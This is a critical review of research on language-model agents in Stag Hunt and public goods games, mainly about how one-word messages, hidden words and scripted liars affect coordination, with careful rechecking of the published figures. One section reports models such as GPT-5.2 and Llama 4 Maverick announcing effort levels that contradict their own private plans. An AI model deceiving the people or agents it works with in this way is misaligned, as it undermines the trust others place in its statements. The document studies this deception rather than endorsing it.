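Action names worked almost at once in both experiments. In Ankara, players chose stag 69% of the time in the first four rounds, about twice the rate without messages. In Hong Kong, groups with changing partners did better with names over the whole session than with symbols after 50 rounds of practice. Symbols also had less predictable results, since some groups learned opposite codes and others learned none.

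The Hong Kong figures can't be applied to the Stag Hunt. In the Battle of the Sexes, whatever meaning a symbol is given, one player in each pair has a reason to resist it. Stag hunters have no such conflict and might settle on a meaning sooner, particularly if they reason that stag is the only action worth signalling. But a player who wrongly reads a symbol as "stag" gives up a safe payoff, which the Battle of the Sexes doesn't offer.

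The Hong Kong announcements also came from a computer rather than a player, so the experiment isolates one advantage of an action name, which is that everyone knows which action it refers to. A player who says "stag" is also expressing an intention, and the others have to decide whether to believe it. None of these experiments had players send one another meaningless symbols before a Stag Hunt, so they don't show how much of the success of "stag" comes from its clear reference and how much from the intention behind it.

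## The one-word experiment with language models

Madmoun and Lahlou let each language-model agent broadcast any single word before each round of the four-player Stag Hunt. The agents had no set list of messages, so each had to choose a word that the others would both understand and believe.

### How the game ran

The players were four models from 2024 whose weights anyone can download: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different answers.

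Madmoun and Lahlou used mixed groups, which had one of each model, and paired groups, which had two models from one family and two from another. Each game lasted three rounds, so the highest possible score was 30 points, and a player who always hunted hare got 9.

The groups that could talk got the two prompts described in the first section, one for the word and one for the action. The word prompt also said that the word should help the model coordinate with the others and get the best outcome for itself, and suggested asking what word would "convince others to coordinate with me for my benefit". The action prompt described four stag hunters as "the best collective outcome" and hunting hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome".

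The silent groups got one prompt a round, with the same payoffs and the same two descriptions, plus instructions to consider "the risk of coordination failure" and predict what the others would do. The prompt also gave the number of rounds as ten, although the games lasted three. If anything, this mismatch should have encouraged the silent players to try stag early, since a longer game leaves more time to benefit from getting the others to choose it too.

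### Two sets of results

The table shows how often the groups cooperated. Its last two columns give two different figures for the same games.

| Group | No words | One word, original figures | One word, revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (four different models) | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Paired (two families, two models each) | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100% |

The original preprint gave the lower figures, and the conference paper that Madmoun and Lahlou published in March 2026 still gives 48.3%. A revised preprint from the same month gives the higher figures.

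According to the original figures, one word got mixed groups to cooperate about half the time and had no effect on paired groups, but according to the revised figures, it got both kinds of group to cooperate almost every time.

The payoffs support the revised figures. Paired groups that could talk averaged 30.0 points with no variation, which is possible only if every group succeeded in all three rounds. Groups that succeeded in half their rounds could have averaged at most 19.5.

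The arithmetic also suggests that the original calculation divided successful rounds by stages instead of by rounds, though this is an inference. If each condition had 30 games, as in the paper's experiments on training, it had 90 rounds, and the 52.2% for silent paired groups is 47 out of 90. Each round with talk has a word stage and an action stage, so 90 rounds contain 180 stages. The original figures for the talking groups are 87 out of 180 and 90 out of 180, and the revised ones are 87 out of 90 and 90 out of 90. Dividing by stages would have halved the talking groups' results and left the silent groups' results unchanged, which is the pattern in the table.

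The follow-up by El Mir and colleagues, which Lahlou co-wrote, cites the 96.7% figure but found 77% with the same four models in its own unrestricted games. The effect may therefore be somewhat smaller than the revised figures suggest.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. The rounds within a game influence one another, so it is safer to count games than rounds. If each condition had 30 games, none of the silent mixed groups succeeded in any round, while at least 27 of the 30 talking groups succeeded in all three. It is less clear how much of the difference the words themselves caused.

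### Why the silent groups failed

If the 0% is a group cooperation rate, one model that always hunted hare could explain it, because every mixed group contained all four models.

Madmoun and Lahlou say silent paired groups did better because they had a built-in coordination advantage. Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt will often make the same choice, so a paired group needs roughly two favourable decisions where a mixed group needs four. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every model hunted stag 72% of the time and copies always agreed, paired groups would succeed 52% of the time, but mixed groups would still succeed 27%.

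The results fit better with a single holdout, meaning one model that always hunts hare while the other three always hunt stag. Mixed groups would then never succeed. Paired groups would succeed half the time if all six possible pairings of the four families were equally common, because three of the six leave out the holdout's family.

The payoffs are also consistent with one pair hunting stag and the other hunting hare in failed rounds. Silent paired groups averaged 17.9 points a game. At their group rate of 52.2%, the average would be 17.8 if the pairs split this way in every failed round, and 20.0 if everyone hunted hare in those rounds.

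This is a guess, and some evidence counts against its simplest form. El Mir and colleagues found that two of the four models, Mixtral and DeepSeek, rarely hunted stag when told they could read only their neighbours' words. If those two never hunted stag, only one pairing in six would succeed, so either some pairings were more common than others or the models behaved differently when no words were exchanged.

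Language models can sometimes settle on stag without exchanging words. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play 20 rounds of a Stag Hunt without sending messages. Stag again succeeded only if everyone chose it. In the condition with the least information, each player knew only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last round. The players still settled on stag, and seeing more of one another's past moves made almost no difference. Stag should be riskier for a group of ten than for a group of four, but these groups had no second model that might refuse to choose it.

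The silent players in the four-player game also couldn't know whether they were playing with copies of themselves, because the prompts didn't name the models. That information can affect how models play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. In a Stag Hunt, the score affected the models' choices mostly when it was low.

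### Whether "stag" worked better than other words

According to Madmoun and Lahlou, "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some models first tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which Madmoun and Lahlou judge less effective because these words didn't refer directly to an action. They think "stag" worked mainly because it was clear.

"Stag" made up 73% of the messages in successful rounds, which shows that the word was popular. Judging whether it worked better than other words would also require its share of the messages in failed rounds. If that share was also 73%, "stag" worked no better than the alternatives.

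The experiment also produced very few failures to learn from. If the mixed groups succeeded in 87 of 90 rounds, they sent 348 words in successful rounds and only 12 in failed ones. About 254 of the 348 words (73%) were "stag" and 94 were something else. Even if none of the 12 words in the failed rounds was "stag", the other words would have preceded success 94 times out of 106, or 89% of the time. If the 73% also covers the paired groups, which never failed, the 89% rises to 94%.

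These successes don't prove that "together" works on its own. "Stag" made up 73% of the words in cooperative rounds, or about three of the four words in an average round. A player who read "together" had usually read "stag" as well, and may have been responding to that.

The models also chose their own words, which makes any comparison between words unreliable. A model that had already decided to hunt stag may have been more likely to say "stag", so the word could have accompanied success without causing it. The other words were also more common early on, before a group had any successful rounds. Later, the players could see that everyone had hunted stag in the previous round, and they might have kept hunting it whatever anyone said.

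Two examples of models' written reasoning from the games run by El Mir and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that a signal has to name the action. In one, Qwen took "stag", "Together", "coordinate" and "pledge" all as signs of a strong intention to hunt stag, though only the first names an action in the game. In the other, every player sent "stag", but GPT-4o wrote that the differences in capitalisation might indicate uncertainty, and it hunted hare. Models' explanations aren't always a reliable guide to their choices, however.

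A better test would assign the words at random, regardless of which word each model would have chosen. It could then compare groups whose members all had to say "together" with groups whose members all had to say "stag".

### Talk in a public goods game

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a game where, in its standard form, cooperation costs the individual something. Each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes *c* tokens receives

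(20 − *c*) + (1.6 / 4) × (all four contributions added together).

Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. After the contributions, players can spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes three away from its target.

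A promise to contribute is as weak as a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the punishment outweighs the gain from keeping the tokens.

In a second version, the multiplier was 4.0. With four players, each contributed token then becomes four tokens, one for each player, and the contributor gets the full token back. The formula reduces to

20 + (the other three players' contributions).

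A player's own contribution no longer affects their payoff. Madmoun and Lahlou call this the high-stakes setting, and the group does have more to gain, since full contribution gives each player 80 tokens instead of 32. But players no longer gain by keeping their tokens, and if there is any chance of punishment for giving too little, even a selfish player does better by contributing everything.

The first two columns of figures below show the reported results. The last two show what the average player would have earned at those contribution rates without punishment, so actual payoffs can only be lower.

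| Multiplier and condition | Tokens contributed | Reported payoff | Most possible in six rounds | Most possible in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, no talk | 48% | 184.4 | 154.6 | 257.6 |
| 1.6, talk | 71% | 127.5 | 171.1 | 285.2 |
| 4.0, no talk | 55% | 457.9 | 318 | 530 |
| 4.0, talk | 100% | 480.0 | 480 | 800 |

At 1.6, talk raised contributions, but the reported payoff fell by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to players becoming targets for exploitation and punishment when they signalled cooperative intentions. At 4.0, talk raised contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly.

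The payoffs are hard to reconcile with the stated length of ten rounds. Full contribution at 4.0 pays 80 tokens a round, or 800 over ten rounds, but the talking groups got 480.0, which is exactly six rounds' worth. The silent groups must have played more than six rounds, because both their payoffs are above the six-round maximum. Most likely, the talking groups played six rounds and the silent groups ten. This too is an inference, but Madmoun and Lahlou mention a six-round public goods game elsewhere in the paper.

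If the talking groups also played only six rounds at 1.6, talk did not reduce payoffs. They would have earned 21.3 tokens per player per round, compared with 18.4 for the silent groups over ten rounds. Punishment would have cost each player about 7.3 tokens a round in both conditions, so talk would not have increased it. If the talking groups played ten rounds, they earned only 12.8 tokens per player per round and lost more than half their income to punishment. The claim that talk backfired therefore depends on how many rounds they played.

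Talk can hurt cooperators in games of this kind. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of Gemma 3 12B choose each round between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning, which kept the shared supply going. Some were told to be benevolent and some to deceive. When one deceiver played with three benevolent models, messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and reduced each benevolent model's from 2.14 to 1.38.

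Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that messages could lower payoffs in groups with no deceiver. In groups of one benevolent and three neutral players, the total payoff fell from 9.38 without messages to 8.38 with them, because the players coordinated on cleaning so well that they left apples unpicked. This problem doesn't arise in a Stag Hunt, where players can't cooperate too much.

### The check on other models

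Madmoun and Lahlou write that GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, showed the same pattern of 0% cooperation without talk and perfect coordination with it. They tested these models and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the public goods game with a multiplier of 4.0, so the results don't show that the models would behave the same way in the Stag Hunt.

A player who hunts stag alone gives up a certain 3 points, but in the other game, a player who contributes alone at a multiplier of 4.0 loses nothing and so can contribute without being confident that the others will. Talk may have helped these models choose between options that were equally good for them, which is easier than getting them to take a risk.

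The payoffs in this check have the same problem as before. The talking groups again got exactly 480.0, which equals six rounds of full contribution. The silent groups got 192.1. If their 0% means that nobody contributed anything, that is more than the 120 they could have earned at most in six rounds, but within the maximum of 200 for ten.

### Talk compared with lessons from earlier games

The paper's other main experiment tested whether the models could learn to cooperate through practice. They played two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a short public goods game before the full public goods game with punishment. After each of the earlier games, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, studied the results and wrote a strategic lesson, which went into the players' later prompts.

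Players who went through the whole sequence averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for players who had no lessons. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average rose to 251.1. The content of the lessons therefore lowered the scores. Many lessons summarised games in which cooperation had collapsed, which left players pessimistic about cooperating in a game where it could have benefited them.

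Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple communication may be more reliable than training by experience for coordination problems. But they tested lessons only in the public goods game, so they never compared the two methods in the Stag Hunt. In the public goods game with the standard multiplier, reported payoffs fell by 31% with talk and by 27% with the full set of lessons. If the talking groups did play fewer rounds, the 31% figure means little.

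The baseline also differs between the two experiments. Players without talk or lessons averaged 211.7 tokens in the training experiment and 184.4 in the talk experiment, in what appears to be the same game. That 27-token gap is nearly half the drop that Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to talk.

### What the prompts may have contributed

Madmoun and Lahlou see the Stag Hunt results as evidence that the models can understand the value of communication, converge on a shared signal and trust others to honour it. The prompts helped with all three. They included the purpose of the message, which was to coordinate, and the name of each action, so the models already had an obvious signal to use. They also instructed the models to consider whether the words they read showed an intention to cooperate.

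A person given the same instructions would have had the same help, and the fixed menus in laboratory experiments give even more. But the silent models got none. Their prompt emphasized the risk of failure, while the talking models had just completed a stage focused on how to get everyone to coordinate. The change from 0% to 96.7% is the combined effect of the words and the different instructions.

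Madmoun and Lahlou did not test groups that went through both stages but received irrelevant words, such as "teapot" or "Tuesday", which would have helped to separate the effect of the words from that of the prompts. If these groups also hunted stag, the prompts would account for most of the cooperation. Without this control, the experiment can't rule out that models would cooperate after any exchange that led them to reason about coordination.

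The game's name may also have influenced the models' choices. The prompts called it a Stag Hunt, and a model may have been trained on many texts that present hunting stag as the cooperative choice. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* acknowledges that models may sometimes match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning about the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design without this cue, in which the prompts show the payoffs but call the actions A and B and never name the game.

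The silent mixed groups also saw the name of the game and the words "best collective outcome" but still failed, so those cues were not enough by themselves.

### Later tests with other models

All four original models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Later experiments provide some evidence about newer models, but they also change the game or leave out the comparison with silence.

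El Mir and colleagues kept the four-player game and nearly the same prompts, but in some groups they replaced one or two of the original models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every group could send words, so these games can't show whether the newer models need them to settle on stag. They might do so without words, as Ilami and Heydari's copies of Qwen did.

In two-player games, talk has sometimes made coordination worse. *When Numbers Start Talking* describes Stag Hunts in which one player had cooperative instructions and the other had selfish ones. For one of the models tested, cooperation in these games fell to 27% when the players could exchange ordinary language. The selfish instructions may explain some of the difference from Madmoun and Lahlou's results, since they told all their players to maximise their own score but gave none of them a personality.

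Models may also differ in how seriously they take an announcement. *When Agents Lie* covers repeated games played by several models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In mixed groups, some models treated public announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences reached 5 points, appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The mixed groups in the one-word experiment did not have this problem, perhaps because a model that said "stag" and hunted hare would have gained nothing from the others' trust.

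## What happens when the words are false or partly hidden

In the one-word experiment, every player saw every word and no player was told to lie. El Mir and colleagues changed these two features one at a time. They kept the four-player game, the four models and nearly the same prompts, but lengthened each game to five rounds. They played 20 games in each of 12 conditions, then repeated all of them with two other groups of models, in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced some of the originals.

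With no interference and no scripted players, groups succeeded in 77% of rounds. The share of individual stag choices fell from 98% in the first round to 85% by the fifth. Only about two of the 80 first-round choices were hare, so at most two of the 20 groups failed in that round, but about 23 of the 100 rounds failed overall. One stray hare choice can look like a betrayal, and some of these models don't go back to stag after seeing one.

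The models ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt produces nearly the same answer every time. Twenty games that start from identical prompts are therefore more like one game replayed with small variations than 20 independent tests, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

### A player who always says "stag" and hunts hare

In the first test, a program took over one player, picked at random for each game. It always said "stag" and always hunted hare, so no group could succeed. The table gives the percentage of the other players' choices that were stag.

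| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One player who says "stag" but hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The false "stag" worked once. From the second round on, each prompt included what every player had said and done, and the other players chose hare more than half the time.

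It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the lie, because El Mir and colleagues had no comparison group in which one player honestly said "hare" and hunted hare. Such a player would also have made success impossible in all five rounds. The lie itself deprived the three other players of a guaranteed 3 points each in the first round, and after that they could see what the liar did.

The damage also depends on the rule that all four must hunt stag. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran a Stag Hunt with newer models, including GPT-5.2, in which three stag hunters out of five were enough. A program reversed some players' choices, changing both the action and the public report of it, so the reports still matched what happened. With one reversed player, groups succeeded in 97% of rounds. With four, they succeeded in only 12%, although the choices the models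 had originally made would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the collapse was therefore the program's doing. (The prompts also told the models to help the group coordinate, which may have kept them hunting stag.)

### Models that stop and models that persist

The models split into two groups after a betrayal, so the 43% in the second round doesn't mean that every model became hesitant. El Mir and colleagues counted the games in which a model hunted hare for the rest of the game after the first betrayal. Mixtral did so in 13 of 13 games and DeepSeek in 19 of 19, but Llama in only 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15.

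The models that stopped hunting stag averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. A player who hunts stag in the first round and hare in the other four earns 12 points, or 2.4 a round, so the models that stopped did about as well as possible after being fooled once. An average of 0.45 means hunting stag in about 85% of rounds and earning no points in them.

Two samples of reasoning suggest that the camps understood the words in much the same way. In the second round of one game, Mixtral read "commit", "Stag" and "commit" as commitments to hunt stag, but noted that the fourth player had said "stag" and hunted hare the round before, and chose hare. In the fifth round of another game, Qwen gave the trusting response to "pledge" and similar words mentioned in the last section. It acknowledged that one player had hunted hare throughout, but suggested that the repeated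 friendly words might reflect growing trust, and chose stag. Both models connected "commit" and "pledge" with stag, although neither word names an action, but they differed in how much weight they gave to a player's record.

GPT-4o fits neither camp well. In 12 of its 27 games in the replacement groups, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these games, the message named the action exactly, but GPT-4o saw possible doubt in the capital letters of "stag". It also had sounder reasons, including the lack of any history and the guaranteed 3 points.

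El Mir and colleagues count these early hare hunters among the models that switched permanently after a betrayal, which gives GPT-4o 27 out of 27. In separate games with five or six players, GPT-4o switched permanently in only 10 of 27, which places it among the models that persisted. Qwen scored 7 out of 15 in one replacement group, one game short of changing category. Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always stopped and Llama nearly always persisted, but the division is less clear for the other models.

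This behavior also doesn't carry over reliably to other games. Affonso (2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*) tested 25 models in repeated games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 92% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4% after its partner had defected. This matches the Stag Hunt, where it stopped cooperating for good in 17 of 17 four-player games. But Llama 3.3, one of the two persistent models, cooperated only 22% of the time after a defection and even less (14%) after cooperation, so its persistence in the Stag Hunt doesn't look like a general willingness to forgive.

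Newer models may also behave differently from older ones from the same company. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models.

El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative could leave them open to exploitation, which they call a possible "alignment tax", but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether training caused the persistence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is evidence against the idea, since it was highly cooperative with cooperators but stopped cooperating after a betrayal. The persistent models lost points, but the liar gained nothing from this, because a hare hunter in this game earns 3 whatever the others do.

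### A player who lies half the time

Another scripted player always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. Groups with this player succeeded in 12% of rounds. The liar averaged 2.64 points and the others 2.37. El Mir and colleagues describe the difference as an 11% premium extracted from the others' cooperation.

The payoffs don't support that reading. Everyone gets 10 points in a successful round, so the 12% of rounds that succeeded contributed 1.2 points to each average. The rest came from hunting hare, the safe option, which the liar must have done in about 48% of rounds and the others in about 39%. The liar earned slightly more because it hunted hare more often, and it would have averaged 3 points if it had done so every time. The 0.27-point gap is also well within the margins of error (0.80 for the liar and 0.73 for the others).

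If the three other players had all kept hunting stag, half the rounds would have succeeded and each would have averaged 5 points, more than the 3 from hare. But for any one of them, stag was worth the risk only if the other two were at least 60% likely to join as well (a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of success). With Mixtral or DeepSeek in the group, stag was no longer worth the risk after the first betrayal.

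### When models break their word without a script

Models sometimes make false announcements on their own, even where they have little to gain. One game in *When Agents Lie* gave five copies of a model a choice of effort from 0 to 5. Each player's payoff was

3 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (the player's own effort).

If all five choose 5, each earns 5 points. You gain nothing by persuading the others to work harder than you do, because only the lowest effort counts.

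Each model wrote a private plan, announced an effort level and then chose one. In every round, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the effort it had announced and earned the full 5 points. In the first round, GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements and Llama 4 Maverick broke 72%. Over the whole game, about three quarters of these two models' broken announcements already contradicted the private plan, so most were not changes of mind after hearing the others.

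By the tenth round, both models were acting against only about one in ten of their announcements. Llama's average payoff rose from 2.08 to 2.65, but GPT-5.2's rose only from 0.38 to 0.64. GPT-5.2's announcements had become mostly accurate, but the group was still far from the best outcome. Similarly, people in Manchester used believable messages to agree on hare.

### Hiding some of the words

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which players could read only some of the words. In a ring, each player read the words of its two neighbours but not those of the player opposite. In a star, one player at the centre read everyone's words, and the other three read only the centre's. Some groups were told about these limits and others were not.

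| | Every word visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told: group cooperation | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Told: individual cooperation | 82% | 35% | 24% |
| Not told: group cooperation | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Not told: individual cooperation | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The abstract says this "establishes" that coordination failed because agents reasoned about hidden information, not because they lacked it. The body of the paper offers this explanation only as a conjecture, suggesting that a model starts to reason about a player's intentions when it is told it can't hear that player.

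Losing a word needn't prevent coordination. Players in the untold ring read one word fewer than usual and still succeeded every time. Players in the untold star did somewhat worse, so having only one other player's word to go on may have made coordination harder.

But the two sets of prompts differed in more than the notice. The told players also read the instruction "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompts for the untold players left out the number of players, and the history in those prompts left out everything done or said by players whose words were hidden.

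The first column of the table shows that these differences matter. Nobody's words were hidden there, yet the told groups succeeded in 70% of rounds and the untold groups in all of them. The ordinary games, whose prompts also had no notice about visibility, had a 77% success rate. With every word visible, there was nothing to remove from the history, so the only remaining difference that El Mir and colleagues list is that the untold prompts left out the number of players. They don't explain why success rose from 77% to 100% without it. At temperature 0, a small change of wording could tip the same decision in almost every game.

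The shortened history can't explain the collapse, because most told groups failed before there was any history. In the ring, told groups succeeded in 5% of rounds, or five out of 100, so at least 15 of the 20 groups failed in the first round, and in the star all 20 did. Every untold group in the ring succeeded in its first round.

The missing player count is a more serious problem. An ordinary prompt introduced the messages as "the 4 words broadcast by all players", and the untold version dropped the 4. A player in the ring who read two words besides its own could reasonably conclude that it was in a three-player game and had heard from everybody. A player at the edge of the star could think it had only one partner. Choosing stag requires less confidence in each of the other players when the group is smaller, so the untold players may have been cooperating in what looked like a safer game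 with no words missing.

Some caution was reasonable in the told games. Suppose a player is 90% sure of anyone it has heard say "stag". In the ring, it should still hunt stag if the silent player seems at least 37% likely to do so (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.3). At the edge of the star, two players are silent, and each must seem about 58% likely to hunt stag. One missing word is a fairly weak reason to give up on stag in the ring, so the models that did so probably treated the silent player as quite unlikely to hunt stag, or predicted that the others would treat it that way.

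The prompt may have encouraged that suspicion by asking whether it was safe to cooperate. This question seems to have appeared in every prompt that told agents about the limits, so no group learned of the limits without also reading it. If so, the question did little harm when every word was visible, since 70% is close to the 77% in ordinary games. It would have mattered more once agents had an unseen player to worry about.

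*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) provides separate evidence that warnings can make agreement less likely. Groups of models had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number. They had no preference for any particular number, and none of them was malicious. Groups of Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 59% of games when the prompt warned that malicious players might be present, and in 75% when it instead assured them that everyone was honest. The gap therefore combines the effects of a warning and a reassurance.

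The models in the told ring split the same way they had after a betrayal. Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek only 8% and Mixtral 7%. The group rate of 5% is therefore mostly due to DeepSeek and Mixtral, which almost always refused. Both hunted stag every time in the untold ring, and El Mir and colleagues infer that the split comes from how the prompt frames the game, not from a fixed trait of the models.

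They also put a liar into the told star and report that the two problems compound each other. The others hunted stag 13% of the time with the liar at the centre and 28% with the liar at the edge, compared with 24% without a liar. The told star had already reduced stag hunting so much that a liar at the edge made no visible difference.

The remaining explanation is narrower than the one in the abstract. These models could coordinate on stag with some words missing if nothing in the prompt suggested that anyone was unheard. They mostly failed when the prompt included a notice that words were hidden and a question about the danger. The results don't show whether the notice alone would have stopped them, or whether they would have treated the unseen players as a risk without the question. Two further conditions would help settle this, one with the notice but not the question, and one that hides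 words without notice but still states that there are four players.

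## Experiments that change or remove the content of the message

Some of the apparent effect of communication might come from the extra text, regardless of its content. Researchers can test this by replacing real messages with irrelevant text or random numbers.

The two main experiments that change or remove the message's content both use a Stag Hunt in which a hare hunter earns more if the other player hunts stag. Aumann's objection applies to these games because a player who plans to hunt hare has a reason to sound cooperative.

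### Steadier play

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, two copies of a small language model played each other for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and four games: the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift (which resembles Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The prompts presented each game in six settings, such as business, friendship and diplomacy. For each combination of model, game and setting, the study ran 100 silent pairs and 100 talking pairs, or 19,200 pairs in all.

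In the talking pairs, each player wrote one short sentence before every round without seeing the other's. The prompts told players not to disclose what they would do, so these sentences should have been closer to a general appeal like "together" than to the name of an action like "stag". The paper doesn't report how well the models followed this instruction.

The main measure is switching, the share of rounds from the second onwards in which a player changed action. A player who alternates between stag and hare scores 100%, and one who never changes scores 0%. Switching measures persistence rather than coordination, so if one player always hunts stag and the other always hunts hare, the pair scores 0% even though it fails to coordinate in every round.

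Across all models, games and settings, players switched actions between rounds an average of 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Independent random choices can't explain the higher figure, because a player who picks stag with probability *p* each round switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. In Stag Hunts without messages, 88% of Qwen's players and 66% of Granite's alternated, changing their action in every round.

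The table shows the Stag Hunt results without and then with messages.

| Model | Switching | Individual stag choices | Both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% → 10.1% | 48% → 92% | 38% → 88% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% → 14.7% | 57% → 86% | 28% → 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% → 11.5% | 91% → 92% | 83% → 87% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% → 24.6% | 87% → 86% | 75% → 76% |
| Average | 53.9% → 15.2% | 71% → 89% | 56% → 83% |

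(The paper's supplement gives only the average for the last column. The figures for each model follow from the published stag rates and payoffs.)

Messages improved coordination as well as persistence, but nearly all the improvement came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, Qwen's players mostly alternated between stag and hare in step with each other, and both hunted hare in about 42% of rounds. Granite's players were often out of step, so one hunted stag and the other hare in about 59% of rounds. Gemma and Falcon already hunted stag most of the time and changed little when messages were added.

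This is also an easy Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters get 5 points each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is the better choice if the partner is more than one-third likely to choose it, so even a player with no idea what the partner will do should hunt stag. Doubt about the partner is therefore a poor explanation for alternating. The researchers suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, but they didn't test this. Messages may have affected Qwen and Granite more by breaking that habit than by building trust.

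The prompts always called the cooperative choice A and listed it first. Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers never swapped the labels, so some of the increase could come from a preference for the label A.

The effect also depended on the setting. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. Two of those five were Stag Hunts in which the prompts described Gemma's players as friends or colleagues.

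### Irrelevant text in place of a message

To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers replayed 38,400 decisions from the talking pairs. In each replay, they changed only the latest message and kept the rules, the history and all earlier messages the same. In some versions they deleted the message, and in others they replaced it with four plain facts, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green."

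Instead of recording a single choice, they read off the probability that the model gave to action A. If that probability is *p* in one round and *p*′ in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

*p*(1 − *p*′) + (1 − *p*)*p*′.

A model that chooses A with 90% probability in both rounds is expected to switch 18% of the time. If that probability falls to 10% in the second round, the expected switching rate is 82%. A message can therefore reduce switching in two ways, by making the model's choice within a round less random or by keeping its probabilities from shifting between rounds.

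The next table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced expected switching, compared with no latest message. A negative number means the text increased it. The figures pool all four games.

| Latest text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The player's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
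| Plain facts, labelled as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Plain facts, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The results for Qwen are the clearest evidence that content matters. When the prompt attributed the text to the partner, a real message did 21 points better than the plain facts. Unrelated text also made Qwen's choices somewhat steadier, almost entirely by making it more certain within each round. Real messages had the same effect and also reduced changes in its choice between rounds.

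In Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as a real message. Some of the steadying effect of messages in that model may come just from having more text in the prompt.

All four models played less steadily when the partner seemed to be reciting irrelevant facts than when it seemed to have sent a real message. In Gemma and Granite, the difference arose because the irrelevant facts made play less steady, while the real message had almost no effect. These results suggest that groups exchanging words such as "teapot", which Madmoun and Lahlou did not test, would not have played as if they had heard "stag". The evidence is indirect because it concerns steadiness in much smaller models.

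Qwen responded just as well to its own sentence when the prompt attributed it to the partner. It can't have learned anything about the partner's plans from a sentence it wrote itself. The two players were copies and probably wrote similar things, so a plausible message attributed to the partner may have been enough.

The replay changed only one message at a time, which is an important limit. The rest of the prompt came from a game in which the players had been exchanging messages and had often settled into a routine. This may explain why Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points on average in complete games with messages, even though its latest message made almost no difference in the replay. The earlier messages, or the act of writing a message, could have caused the drop. A stronger test would run whole games in which every message was irrelevant.

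The researchers also looked inside two of the models for the effect of content. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they identified a component of the model's internal activity that differed between cooperative and self-interested messages, and removed it each time the model chose an action. In Qwen, removing it at one late layer raised switching between actions from 6% to 70%, and Falcon also became much less steady. The models apparently used this component to keep to a course of action. But the researchers didn't compare this with removing a random component, so the disruption may not be specific to the messages' content.

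### When the message and the last action disagree

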